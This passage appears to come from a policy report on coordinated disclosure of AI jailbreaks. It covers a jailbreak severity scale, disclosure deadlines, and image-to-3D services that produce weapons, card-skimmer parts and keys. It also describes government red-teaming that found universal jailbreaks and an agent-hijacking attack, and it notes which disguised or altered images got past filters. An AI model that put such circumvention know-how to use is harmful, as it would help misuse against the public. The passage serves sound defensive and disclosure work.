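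The public evidence supports Anthropic's account better than the government's. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and an independent expert who read the paper agreed with the company about what it showed. The government may have had better evidence from the five other companies, but it did not publish any. According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers tested three of Anthropic's models. If they had also tested a few rival products, officials would have had an answer to the main question before they acted.

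### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

In response, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks. The scale, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

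Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
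- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public method gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, gets zero.

The scorer adds up the four numbers to get a provisional level, which the company can raise but not lower. The company might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one, or if no fix is likely soon. The last reason is sensible because a danger that nobody can fix soon is surely more serious, whatever it implies about an embargo. Under Transluce's policy, by contrast, the lack of a feasible fix weakens the presumption in favor of a private warning.

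If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known the technique is.

The Amazon finding makes a good worked example, because the two sides would score it so differently:

| Criterion | As Anthropic and Moussouris describe it | As the administration describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since weaker models gave the same results | Very large, since it opened Mythos's full abilities |
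| Breadth | Narrow, limited to routine repair work | Wide, covering most kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate at most, with several manual steps | Not stated |
| Discoverability | High | High |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Both sides could accept that the technique was easy to discover, and Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris herself found it simple. On the administration's reading, this makes the finding more serious, but on hers it hardly matters, because an easy way to get something everyone already has is not very dangerous.

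The framework would have shown that the dispute depended almost entirely on one factual question, though it would not have settled the dispute by itself. A few engineers with access to the report and some rival models could have answered that question in a day or two. Identifying the question would have been much more useful than a letter without details.

### Measuring severity against tools already available

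Because capability gain decides the grade, the same model behavior can be graded differently at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the grade is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

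This is right for deciding what to fix first. A developer with ten reports and one free engineer should not begin with the one that gives attackers nothing new. This approach also protects finders from the kind of overreaction that followed the Amazon report. But it means a grade needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, and someone should regrade an old finding if circumstances change.

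The comparison can also mislead in several ways. Existing tools include other AI models, even the developer's own, and five of the eight models that reproduced the Fable exploit were earlier or smaller Claude models. If each release makes a capability widely available, the next model to have it scores zero, and a series of individually harmless steps can lead to a quite dangerous result. Rival companies can also excuse each other this way. If five companies' services all help with the same crime, each company can truthfully say that the other four already do, so none has a reason to be the first to stop. A low score is therefore a better reason to stay calm than to leave the flaw unfixed.

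A tool can also be available to someone who can't use it. The CJS framework gives the most weight to output that helps experts, and less to output that helps only beginners. This is reasonable in cybersecurity, where skilled attackers do the worst damage. It would be wrong for image-to-3D services, because competent designers can already model a knuckleduster and the whole danger comes from people who lack that skill.

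Liu and colleagues did compare the services with existing tools, and that comparison deserves more attention than the 0.28%. They searched three large file-sharing sites for 83 of their objects and found at least a broadly similar design for 71 and a precise match for 35. Anyone can already download a design for an ordinary knuckleduster, so for that object the services add more convenience than capability. They add much more capability for card-skimmer parts or a key to one particular lock, because hardly anybody would model and share those.

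The study's evidence that its shapes work is strongest where the gain is smallest. The only key that led to a working copy was the luggage key, whose design was already public. The study reports no working copy of an individual's house key, where the gain could be large. A fair grade for the whole finding would be something like "low for common objects, unproven for unusual ones", which a single number can't express.

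### Who assigns the grade

The obvious objection to CJS is that the company whose safeguard failed decides how serious the failure was. After the Amazon report, Anthropic selected the models for comparison, ran the tests, chose the outside reader and then drafted the scale. This doesn't show that its conclusion was wrong. But capability gain is the criterion that requires the most judgement, and a zero on it settles the grade, so a company that wanted to play down a finding would only have to overstate what existing tools can do. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because it applies after scoring.

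The grade also affects who is told about the problem. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government about "significant" jailbreaks, and it will presumably decide which ones qualify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to tell policymakers that a jailbreak exists, and to tell users and the public once it is safe to do so. A rule that covered every confirmed jailbreak would give the company less discretion.

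Vendors graded the flaws in their own models at DEF CON too. Longpre and colleagues describe the reviewing panel there as independent, but McGregor and colleagues, who sat on it, call it a vendor panel and say that people responsible for OLMo's safety programme staffed it. The panel worked reasonably well, apparently because participants could walk up to the table and argue their case with help from volunteers. The panel changed its rules twice in a day in response to their arguments. Someone who reports by web form can't argue in person or get that help.

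Having someone other than the developer grade a finding doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Finders gain money and reputation from a high grade. Governments have their own motives, and Senator Mark Warner, who supports some controls on AI exports, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about the administration's reasons. The developer at least knows its own system best. A neutral body such as CERT/CC could review disputed grades, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise to do so for cyber findings. According to Anthropic, the center tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and considered them extraordinarily strong.

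Until such a review exists, finders can best protect themselves by scoring the flaw on each criterion in the original report and naming the tools they compared it with. A developer that disagrees then has to say which score it disputes, and anyone with access to the same tools can check who is right.

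## Setting the publication date and handling silence

A finder who warns a developer should give an exact publication date in the first message. "We plan to publish on 22 March" works better than "in about two months" because the company can plan around it and the two sides won't later disagree about when the two months began.

### What a deadline does for each side

A fixed publication date gives the developer a promise of confidentiality until then. It also helps the engineers who want to fix the flaw, since they compete for staff with colleagues who want to launch new features. The finder can plan a paper or talk and doesn't have to keep accepting requests for another month. The date limits how long the flaw is kept secret from the public, who don't know about the negotiation.

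Before Google Project Zero set deadlines, many fixes took more than six months. Afterwards, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team picked these two examples, so other vendors may have improved less.

If the flaw is still unfixed when the deadline arrives, Project Zero publishes anyway. It argues that this barely helps attackers, because its reports usually describe only one of the bugs an attack requires, and anyone who can build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute for that bug. That argument doesn't apply to generative services. A jailbreak may be a paragraph that anyone can paste into a chatbot, and the image-to-3D method only requires uploading a photograph. For dangerous content, the deadline should therefore determine when the public learns about the flaw, while working prompts and files can stay private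 after it passes.

### When the clock starts

CERT/CC counts the time to publication from the initial report. When it coordinates a case, it typically counts from the first *attempted* contact with the vendor. If the count began only when a company acknowledged the report, the company could delay publication by ignoring it. A finder should also count from the day the report is sent, and keep a copy that shows the time and the address it was sent to.

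The countdown to publication should start only once the finder has made a reasonable attempt to contact the company. A message to a sales address shouldn't count. A finder who learns after three weeks that the first address was dead should extend the deadline by some of that time.

The developer may need the working prompts and full outputs before it can start a fix, so the finder should be ready to send them within a day or two of getting a named contact and a secure channel. If the finder takes two weeks to reply, the finder should delay publication by two weeks.

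### Current periods

Disclosure periods range from two weeks to three months. The shortest is the 14-day limit on the open-source security mailing lists, where maintainers share unpublished bugs (Dahlman 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). CERT/CC allows 45 days. It considers this "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. For findings it classes as security vulnerabilities in public systems, Transluce generally waits no longer than 60 days after notifying the developer.

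Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they meet that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. For example, if a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. The extra 30 days make less sense for a hosted model, whose users have nothing to install, but they are still useful when other companies run their own copies of the model.

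Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes first. These periods apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and the company's older 90-day deadline applies until then. They cover bugs that Anthropic finds in other people's software, but generally not flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, which come under a separate policy. Someone who reports a flaw in Claude therefore can't rely on the 30-day target, though they can fairly mention it if Anthropic asks for a much longer wait.

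The last column of the table applies each period to the notice that Liu and colleagues sent on 21 January 2026.

| Body | Normal period | What can change it | End date for a notice sent on 21 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source security lists, according to Dahlman | At most 14 days | Not stated | 4 February |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress; 7 days in all if attackers are using the flaw | 20 February or 7 March |
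| CERT/CC | 45 days | Earlier for active attacks, later for changes to a standard or core component | 7 March |
| Transluce | 60 days | Mutual agreement, if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw | 22 March |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 14 days' grace on request; 7 days in all if attackers are using the flaw | 21 April |

Only Transluce set its deadline for flaws in AI systems. The others set theirs for ordinary software, where flaws are usually fixed with a patch.

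### Whether AI justifies shorter periods

An embargo depends on few other people finding the same flaw before it ends. AI is making that less likely for software. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an AI system doing this work in half an hour, when it used to take experienced engineers days. It also reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors in spring 2026, and that third parties who had independently found the flaw broke the embargo within hours. If others can find the same bug in the same week, a 90-day embargo mainly protects the vendor's schedule.

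Volunteer maintainers clearly can't fix vulnerabilities as fast as they are reported. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that had been patched, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and the true share is probably higher because maintainers may have fixed others without saying so.

The public log in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* suggests that well-funded companies would struggle with 30 days too. Of the 57 reports from 2026 it listed as closed on 3 November, 19 had taken 30 days or less and 29 had taken 45 or less. These figures make vendors look faster than they are because they exclude reports that were still open. Another six reports had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, and five of these concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

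A deadline is awkward to enforce when most recipients miss it. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had left ten of its findings unpublished past its own 90-day limit. Holding back may have been kind to the maintainers, but vendors who notice such delays will take the next deadline less seriously. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) discusses an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants more investment in automated repair and better coordination of patches. Without those, shorter deadlines would mostly mean that more flaws are published before anyone has fixed them.

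The argument for speed is only partly convincing for generative services. Other people may well discover the same jailbreak, but attackers can't download a filter that runs on a company's server and take it apart, as they can with a patch. They can still probe it with requests.

The fastest public example of a repair is the filter that Anthropic trained in under three weeks during the Fable 5 shutdown, when it had strong reasons to hurry. A startup that has only received an email will take longer, because it has to collect examples, train the filter and check that it doesn't reject toy pistols and ordinary house keys. If the startup skips that check to meet a deadline, it may have to switch the filter off when customers complain.

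Sixty days seems a reasonable default for a hosted service. Forty-five days is enough when secrecy protects very little, as with a flaw that any curious customer could discover. Thirty days is too short for most developers unless somebody is already misusing the flaw.

### The image-to-3D calendar

The preprint by Liu and colleagues is dated 10 May 2026, 109 days after the notice. VAST and Tencent therefore had more time than any period in the table allows, and more than twice as long as CERT/CC would have given them.

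It's less clear how long the companies stayed silent. The researchers wrote that they were awaiting a response "as of the time of submission", but they don't give the submission date. Submission in early February would mean about two weeks of silence, which is unremarkable, while submission in early May would mean more than three months. A company could also have replied between submission and 10 May without anyone updating the text. The sentence therefore can't be cited as proof that VAST and Tencent ignored the report until publication.

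A disclosure statement should give the date of each message, the type of address it was sent to, and any reply received by a stated date. It could read, "We wrote to the company's security address on 21 January and again on 28 January, and had received only an automated reply by 8 May." The researchers should update the statement for every public version of the paper.

Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, which was day 27, and many Chinese offices close for a week or more around it. A reminder sent that week would probably have been missed among other mail. Finders should check for holidays in the developer's country before choosing a publication date, and add a week if a long one falls before it.

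### Reminders, a second contact and a coordinator

Silence in the first week usually means little. Around day 7, the finder can send a short reminder in the same thread, repeating the publication date and asking who handles this kind of report. The reminder shouldn't include more dangerous detail than the first message did, even to get attention, because it may be going to the wrong inbox.

The second attempt should go to a different person or by a different route. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* estimates, from the firm's own cases reporting software bugs, that 95% of vendors who say nothing in the first 14 days are unlikely to reply at all. That is one firm's experience with ordinary software, but it suggests that repeatedly emailing the same address is a waste of time. Developers often publish technical reports on their models, and the researchers named in them are good people to try.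 An automated reply, like the one SpaceXAI sent about a universal jailbreak, shows only that the address exists.

After about two weeks without a reply, it makes sense to involve a coordinator. When a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take its own findings to an outside coordinator and to publish when the normal period ends. In the image-to-3D case, day 15 was 5 February. If CERT/CC had accepted the case and written to the companies that day, its usual 45 days would have ended on 22 March, the same day as Transluce's 60-day period. So going to a coordinator needn't delay publication much, though the finder should agree the date with the coordinator at the start.

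Researchers in China may need legal advice first. China's 2021 rules restrict the publication of unfixed vulnerabilities in network products and forbid sharing them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. It is doubtful whether a service that reproduces knuckledusters has a "vulnerability" in that sense, but a university lawyer should answer that question before anyone contacts the developer in Pittsburgh.

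RCE Security publishes as soon as the 14 days pass without an answer, and CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* also lists a vendor's failure to respond as a reason to publish early. Publishing early can be right for a bug in one company's product, because the embargo is achieving nothing, but it's a poor rule for a transferable flaw, because one company may be silent while another is halfway through a repair. In that case, the finder should keep to the common date. A company's silence also doesn't justify releasing a dangerous method.

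### Extensions and refusals

A developer that asks for more time should be able to say how it will use it. Google Project Zero grants its 14 days of grace only if the vendor commits to releasing the fix within them. The team rarely extends the deadline further, and had done so in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of flaws in computer processors, which stayed under embargo for 216 days.

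Model developers can't always promise a finished repair by a set date, so a finder may have to accept other evidence of progress. The most useful evidence is a test version of the filter that the finder can try. A new date with a named person responsible for it is weaker, but still better than "our team is looking into this". One two-week extension seems enough in most cases. The finder should tell all the other affected developers about the extension, because if the flaw works on several models, any of them publishing on the old date would expose the developer that got more time.

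Sometimes the developer replies that it won't fix the flaw, or that the behaviour is not a flaw. In such cases, Project Zero immediately publishes its report with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. The team says this has made vendors assess its reports more carefully. People who report jailbreaks will probably get such refusals fairly often. They can publish the refusal and a general description of the finding without releasing the prompts.

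### Misuse or a leak before the date

If people are already exploiting a flaw, secrecy mostly protects the attackers. Google Project Zero and Anthropic both cut the disclosure period to seven days for actively exploited software flaws, so that users can defend themselves.

The people who can act on dangerous content are often not the service's users. If card skimmers with housings made by an image-to-3D service start turning up on cash machines, banks need to know what to look for, the police need to know where the housings came from, and the developer needs to know that same day. A private alert to those three may do more good than an immediate public post, which would also teach the method to people who hadn't thought of it. The finder can then publish within a week or so, once the banks have had time to check their machines.

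The finder needs some evidence of misuse before cutting the period short. A forum post that describes the method in detail is probably enough to show that others know it. A general rise in weapon designs online isn't enough, because most of them will have been produced without the method.

Embargoes also fail by accident. Willison relays the history of several serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. Wiz Research found the first on 19 August 2026 with the help of AI models, and a coordinated release was planned for October. After a leak, another security firm mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The firm deleted the video, but copies spread, and by 21 October attack code was circulating more widely. Nobody seems to have acted in bad faith, but the secret was two months old and several organisations knew it.

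According to CERT/CC, every embargo depends on circumstances that the parties don't control. It's therefore worth writing a short public statement on the day of the first notice and agreeing with the developers on who may release it. If the finding leaks, the finder then won't have to decide in a hurry which details are safe to publish.

### Paper deadlines and preprints

Academic researchers' conference schedules can distort the embargo. CERT/CC often receives more reports a few months before the big security conferences, such as Black Hat and DEF CON in early August, because speakers have to deal with the bugs they found while preparing their talks. A developer that gets a report in June with a fixed publication date in August may suspect, perhaps rightly, that the date suits the speaker more than the public.

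Reviewers have to keep a submitted paper confidential, so submitting it doesn't count as publication. But submission does show the finding to several strangers, so researchers should tell the developer first. Posting a preprint ends the embargo, even if the conference is six months away. Researchers often want to post one as soon as they submit, to establish that they were first or because a student is applying for jobs, but they can usually wait, for example by submitting in February and posting in April.

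The simplest way to keep the notice period from delaying publication is to send the notice as soon as the main result is solid, while the paper is still a draft. With a 60-day period, a team that wants to post a preprint on 1 May should write to the developers by 2 March. If a rival group has the same finding, the problem is harder, and it is usually best to contact that group and agree on a common publication date.

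A paper's title or an early preprint can also break an embargo. Conferences publish lists of accepted papers, and a title such as "image-to-3D services will copy weapons" reveals the main finding. Preprint servers commonly keep old versions available after authors replace them, so a team can't count on removing a careless detail later.

### Publishing in stages

A finder can release information in stages. Since July 2025 Google Project Zero has announced within a week of each report which company received it, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, while keeping the technical details private. Willis (2025), who introduced the change, was worried about the delay between one company having a fix ready and the companies that depend on its component passing the fix on to users. Developers who build applications on someone else's model are in a similar position, and they would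 know from an early announcement to expect an update.

CERT/CC advises the opposite, "Don't tease", because in its experience a skilled person who knows that some feature has a vulnerability can often find it.

Whether to announce a finding before releasing its details depends on how much the announcement would narrow an attacker's search. An attacker who hears of "a flaw in Apple's image software" still has a great deal of code to read. Attackers learn almost nothing from "a universal jailbreak exists for this chatbot", because they already assume one does. But announcing that a 3D service has a problem with restricted objects reveals the whole finding. Early notice is therefore fairly safe for a jailbreak, but the first public statement about the image-to-3D result should wait for the agreed date.

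Someone who finds a jailbreak might announce at the deadline that it exists and which model it affects, or do so earlier if the developers agree. After a fix, the finder can describe the general type of technique and how long the repair took. They can withhold the exact prompts for much longer, or permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar, a limited embargo followed by public credit for the finder, but they don't say how many days the embargo should last.

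Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for posting methods openly, stopped after the first stage. In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. The Fable 5 shutdown had begun the month before, which made publishing a jailbreak riskier for everyone involved. As of early December, the method was not known to have been released, and no developer was known to have confirmed the jailbreak or announced a fix.

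Withholding the method was the right decision if the jailbreak worked as claimed, but it left outsiders unable to check whether the jailbreak was universal, whether a developer has fixed it, or whether it still works. Pliny could have answered most of those questions without revealing any of the prompt by naming the developers who had received it, saying when they received it, and setting a date to report what they had done.

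## Offering technical help with guardrails

Liu and colleagues offered technical help with stronger guardrails in their notice to VAST, Tencent and the open-source maintainers. Such offers can be vague, and a developer has more reason to accept one that lists what the finder has ready and how much work each item would involve.

### What the finder can offer

The developer's engineers first need a few requests that reliably produce the bad output, so that they can confirm the flaw and later check that it is gone.

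Labelled examples are a larger collection, sorted into harmful and harmless, that the developer can use to train or test a filter. Labelling takes most of the effort. Liu and colleagues had three people check each original photograph against the legal definitions of the restricted objects.

The collection should include hard negatives, which are harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a toy gun, a ring with several holes or the slot of an ordinary card reader. A company with millions of customer uploads may have very few labelled examples of these. A filter trained without them may classify anything shaped like a pistol as a weapon.

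A finder can also build a candidate filter. A working prototype shows that a filter is feasible, which makes it harder for the company to reply that nothing can be done. The company may still not want to run a stranger's code on its servers, and it would have to check the licence and the training data first.

Advice on where to intervene is the easiest help for the finder to give. A 3D service can check the picture before it reaches the model, retrain the model, or check the finished shape before the customer gets it. VAST can do all three. The operator of Lychee Generator, which uses VAST's model, can check pictures and shapes but can't retrain the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove both checks, because only retraining is built into the weights.

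The finder should also offer, at the start, to retest after the fix, because the retest affects which examples to hand over.

### What the image-to-3D guardrail tests found

Liu and colleagues tried a guardrail in each of these places. They first tested four standard filters for unsafe images. The best, Q16, caught 27.3% of the harmful images, and the others caught between 0% and 3.9%. Q16 also flagged 20.1% of the hard negatives, so it barely distinguished weapons from toys.

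The researchers then retrained a general image model, SigLIP2, on 759 harmful and 1,376 harmless pictures. The resulting filter caught 87% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the hard negatives. The comparison may be more useful to VAST or Tencent than the filter, because it suggests that an ordinary nudity-and-gore filter won't solve the problem but that a couple of thousand labelled pictures would help a lot.

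The 87% may be somewhat too high. Many of the harmful pictures are versions of the same originals, and the researchers don't describe keeping all versions of a photograph out of the training data when testing on any of them. A filter trained on one version of a knuckleduster photograph would recognise another version more easily.

The filter was also easier to fool for some objects than for others. Disguised pictures of replica guns often got past it. When the researchers altered pixels to mislead it, its success rate on keys, skimmer parts and firearm components fell from about 0.9 to 0.7. It held up better on hand-held weapons, so it is most reliable for objects whose designs are already easy to find online.

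The researchers retrained the generator to return a plain cube whenever it received a picture of a restricted object. They used 200 harmful shapes, each drawn from 24 angles, and 250 harmless ones to preserve its ordinary abilities. This worked with Tencent's open Hunyuan model, though disguised pictures still got through more often than plain ones. The model lost much of its ability to make harmless objects at first, but gradually recovered with further training.

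The same method failed on the Trellis models, which build a shape in two stages. Retraining the stage that adds fine detail had no effect, and retraining the stage that sets the overall structure broke harmless objects into fragments. A finder who has tested only one design should therefore be careful about telling another developer to retrain its model. Liu and colleagues expect the Hunyuan result to hold for TripoSG, which has a similar design, but didn't test it.

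They compared six kinds of filter for the finished shapes. The best overall was more than 85% accurate but classified only 67.3% of the hard negatives correctly, so it would block about a third of them. A much simpler method, which measures the distances between random points on the surface, classified 87.6% of them correctly but did less well overall.

Finally, the researchers combined the three guardrails. With the Hunyuan model, less than 1% of harmful requests produced a harmful shape, but the combination also blocked about 11% of harmless requests. With Trellis, where they had to leave out the retraining, about 6% of harmful requests succeeded.

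### The cost per million requests

In the combined test, the input filter missed about 30% of the harmful requests and blocked about 4% of the harmless ones. It missed more than in the first test because the researchers had added disguised and altered pictures. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the rates from these tests hold in practice. The input filter would let through 0.30 × 1,000 = 300 harmful requests and block 0.04 × 999,000 = 39,960 harmless ones. The other rows are calculated the same way.

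| Defence | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | About 300 | About 40,000 | 57 |
| Input filter and retrained generator | Fewer than 50 | About 110,000 | About 115 |
| All three guardrails | Fewer than 10 | About 110,000 | About 110 |

Even with the input filter alone, only about one in 58 blocked requests is harmful. Adding the other two guardrails blocks roughly 290 more harmful requests and 70,000 more harmless ones, or about 240 harmless requests for each harmful one.

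These ratios depend heavily on the assumed 1,000 harmful requests in a million. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the filter stops and *f* its false-positive rate, the service blocks *f*(1 − *h*) / (*rh*) harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. With 100 harmful requests in a million instead of 1,000, the input filter's ratio rises from 57 to 571. The finder can't know *h*, but the company can estimate it from its traffic, so it helps to send the formula with the filter's rates.

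The false-positive rates are uncertain too. The harmless items in the combined test seem to have been mostly look-alikes, so customers who upload chairs and cartoon animals would probably trigger the filters less often. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues report the same 11% false-positive rate for the first two guardrails as for all three, as though the output filter never blocked anything harmless. That doesn't fit well with its poor results on hard negatives.

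A developer might refuse the input filter because it annoys 40,000 customers and still lets some photographs through. If the attempts were independent, someone with three different photographs of an object would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one past the filter. A journalist could do the same and report that the company's new weapons filter doesn't work, which may be more embarrassing than having no filter.

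Persuading a company to adopt the full combination is difficult for a different reason. The combination rejects one in nine harmless requests, and many of those may come from game studios and prop makers with good reasons to want a realistic pistol. They could move to a competitor or download an open model. The company would also have to retrain each new version of its generator and check that it still produced ordinary objects properly. It would bear any lost business and all the extra work, while most of the benefit would go to strangers.

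Neither refusal would be unreasonable on these numbers, but a developer could run a second check on what a filter flags instead of blocking all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, describes a fast classifier that passes suspicious conversations to a slower, more careful one. Suppose a second check on a 3D service cleared nine in ten of the harmless pictures that the input filter flagged, and wrongly cleared one in ten of the harmful ones. The service would then block about 4,000 harmless requests instead of 40,000 and let through 370 harmful ones instead of 300, a trade many companies would accept. Liu and colleagues didn't test a second check of this kind, so a finder who wants to offer useful help could start by testing one.

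A company can also exempt customers it trusts. Anthropic lets some users work without certain filters after manually checking that their organisation is legitimate and keeps its information secure. A 3D service could do the same for film studios. Developers sometimes accept more false positives under enough pressure, as Anthropic did with its new filter for Fable 5.

### Repairs that outsiders helped to make

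The best-documented repairs involve Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Most of the public detail comes from the developers, who prefer to describe successes.

The fastest of these repairs took one business day. In July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI at first thought other protections made them impossible to exploit. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Finders can't expect dangerous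 content to be fixed as quickly, because the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities were largely ordinary software bugs that a programmer could correct.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, meeting OpenAI's staff about once a week. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its policies, or retrain its classifiers. In several cases, a configuration fault let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A better filter wouldn't have fixed those cases, so a finder should ask whether the existing filter runs on the route they tested.

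UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many moderation flags. An ordinary user who did the same would probably have lost their account.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect Claude. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but after one universal jailbreak it redesigned the whole safeguard system to stop the wider class of attack. CyberScoop attributes the redesign to the severity of the jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say how long the patches or the redesign took, but it mentions daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

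Both companies gave the institutes far more access than an academic is likely to get, including models without guardrails, unreleased safeguards and internal policies. Anthropic let the testers see its classifiers' scores, and OpenAI let them read its safety monitors' reasoning. UK AISI found some failures that would have been much harder to find without this help. A university team with an ordinary account can supply examples and test the public service, but it can't tell which component failed.

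A year later, the results were more mixed. Four private testing organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything they found before the July launch. UK AISI, however, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

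That fits the institute's wider experience. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes its December 2025 finding that safeguards had improved but every system it tested was still vulnerable. OpenAI later reported that, on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cites new training techniques and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence of Astra's robustness. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the external testers.

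### Retesting after the fix

Even when both sides want a retest, it may not show whether a fix works. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A configuration issue kept the institute from verifying that the final version of the safeguards worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The finder and the developer should agree in advance which version to test, on which date, and who will confirm that customers are using the same one.

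Rerunning the original cases after a fix is necessary but proves little by itself. OpenAI's automated testing of GPT-5.6 found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and after further repairs the same attack succeeded on none. Yet UK AISI kept finding other jailbreaks for the same model. The finder should therefore hold back some examples, as Transluce's policy allows, and these should show different objects from the examples shared with the developer. If the developer has trained on five views of a knuckleduster, a sixth view of the same one is not a fair test of the fix.

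The retest should also include hard negatives and ordinary pictures, because a filter that rejects everything would pass a test containing only pictures of weapons.

Small retests can't support strong claims. If a finder uploads 100 new harmful pictures and the service blocks them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.6%, calculated with the same exact method as the intervals in the earlier section on writing reports. To show that the rate is below 1%, the finder would need about 370 independent pictures with no misses. The image-to-3D study started from only 114 originals, some of them harmless toys. With that many pictures, a team can report that a fix blocks most restricted objects, but not that it blocks 99% of them.

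Since a retest involves deliberately sending harmful requests, the finder should get written permission and ask the company not to close the account during the test. OpenAI switched off automatic bans for UK AISI for this reason. But bans are also part of the defence, so it's worth running a few of the tests from an ordinary account, again with permission.

### Sending sensitive examples

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) faced an extreme version of this problem when they built a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, because the agency couldn't share classified information and the company had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that they could share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It also generated artificial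 test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. But judging from the published percentages, only about 80 prompts were harmless, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 4.5%. When Anthropic tried the classifier on real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second tool correctly cleared by reviewing several flagged conversations together. Artificial examples solved the secrecy problem but couldn't cover everything real users ask about.

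The image-to-3D case is easier because the most useful examples for an input filter are photographs, and a photograph of a knuckleduster is of little use to a criminal. Copyright may be the bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues collected some of their pictures from Google Images and Reddit, and a team that can use such pictures for research may not be free to give them to a company for a commercial product, though it could send links and labels instead.

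An output filter needs shapes, which are more dangerous to send. The developer can avoid the transfer by generating them from the photographs on its own servers. Alternatively, the finder can send only measurements. The simple method that did well on hard negatives reduces each shape to a chart of distances with about 64 numbers, enough to train a filter but almost certainly too few to rebuild a printable object.

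Jailbreak prompts are harder to disguise in this way, because the developer needs the exact wording. The finder should send them through a secure channel and agree with the developer on when the developer will delete its copies.

### Payment, credit and independence

Some researchers will object to doing any of this unpaid. VAST sells access to its model, and a university team that builds a weapons filter for it is doing work that the company should have paid for before launch. If developers can count on free help, they have less reason to hire safety staff. Much of the work would probably fall to doctoral students, who can't publish a paper about adjusting the false-positive rate of a company's filter.

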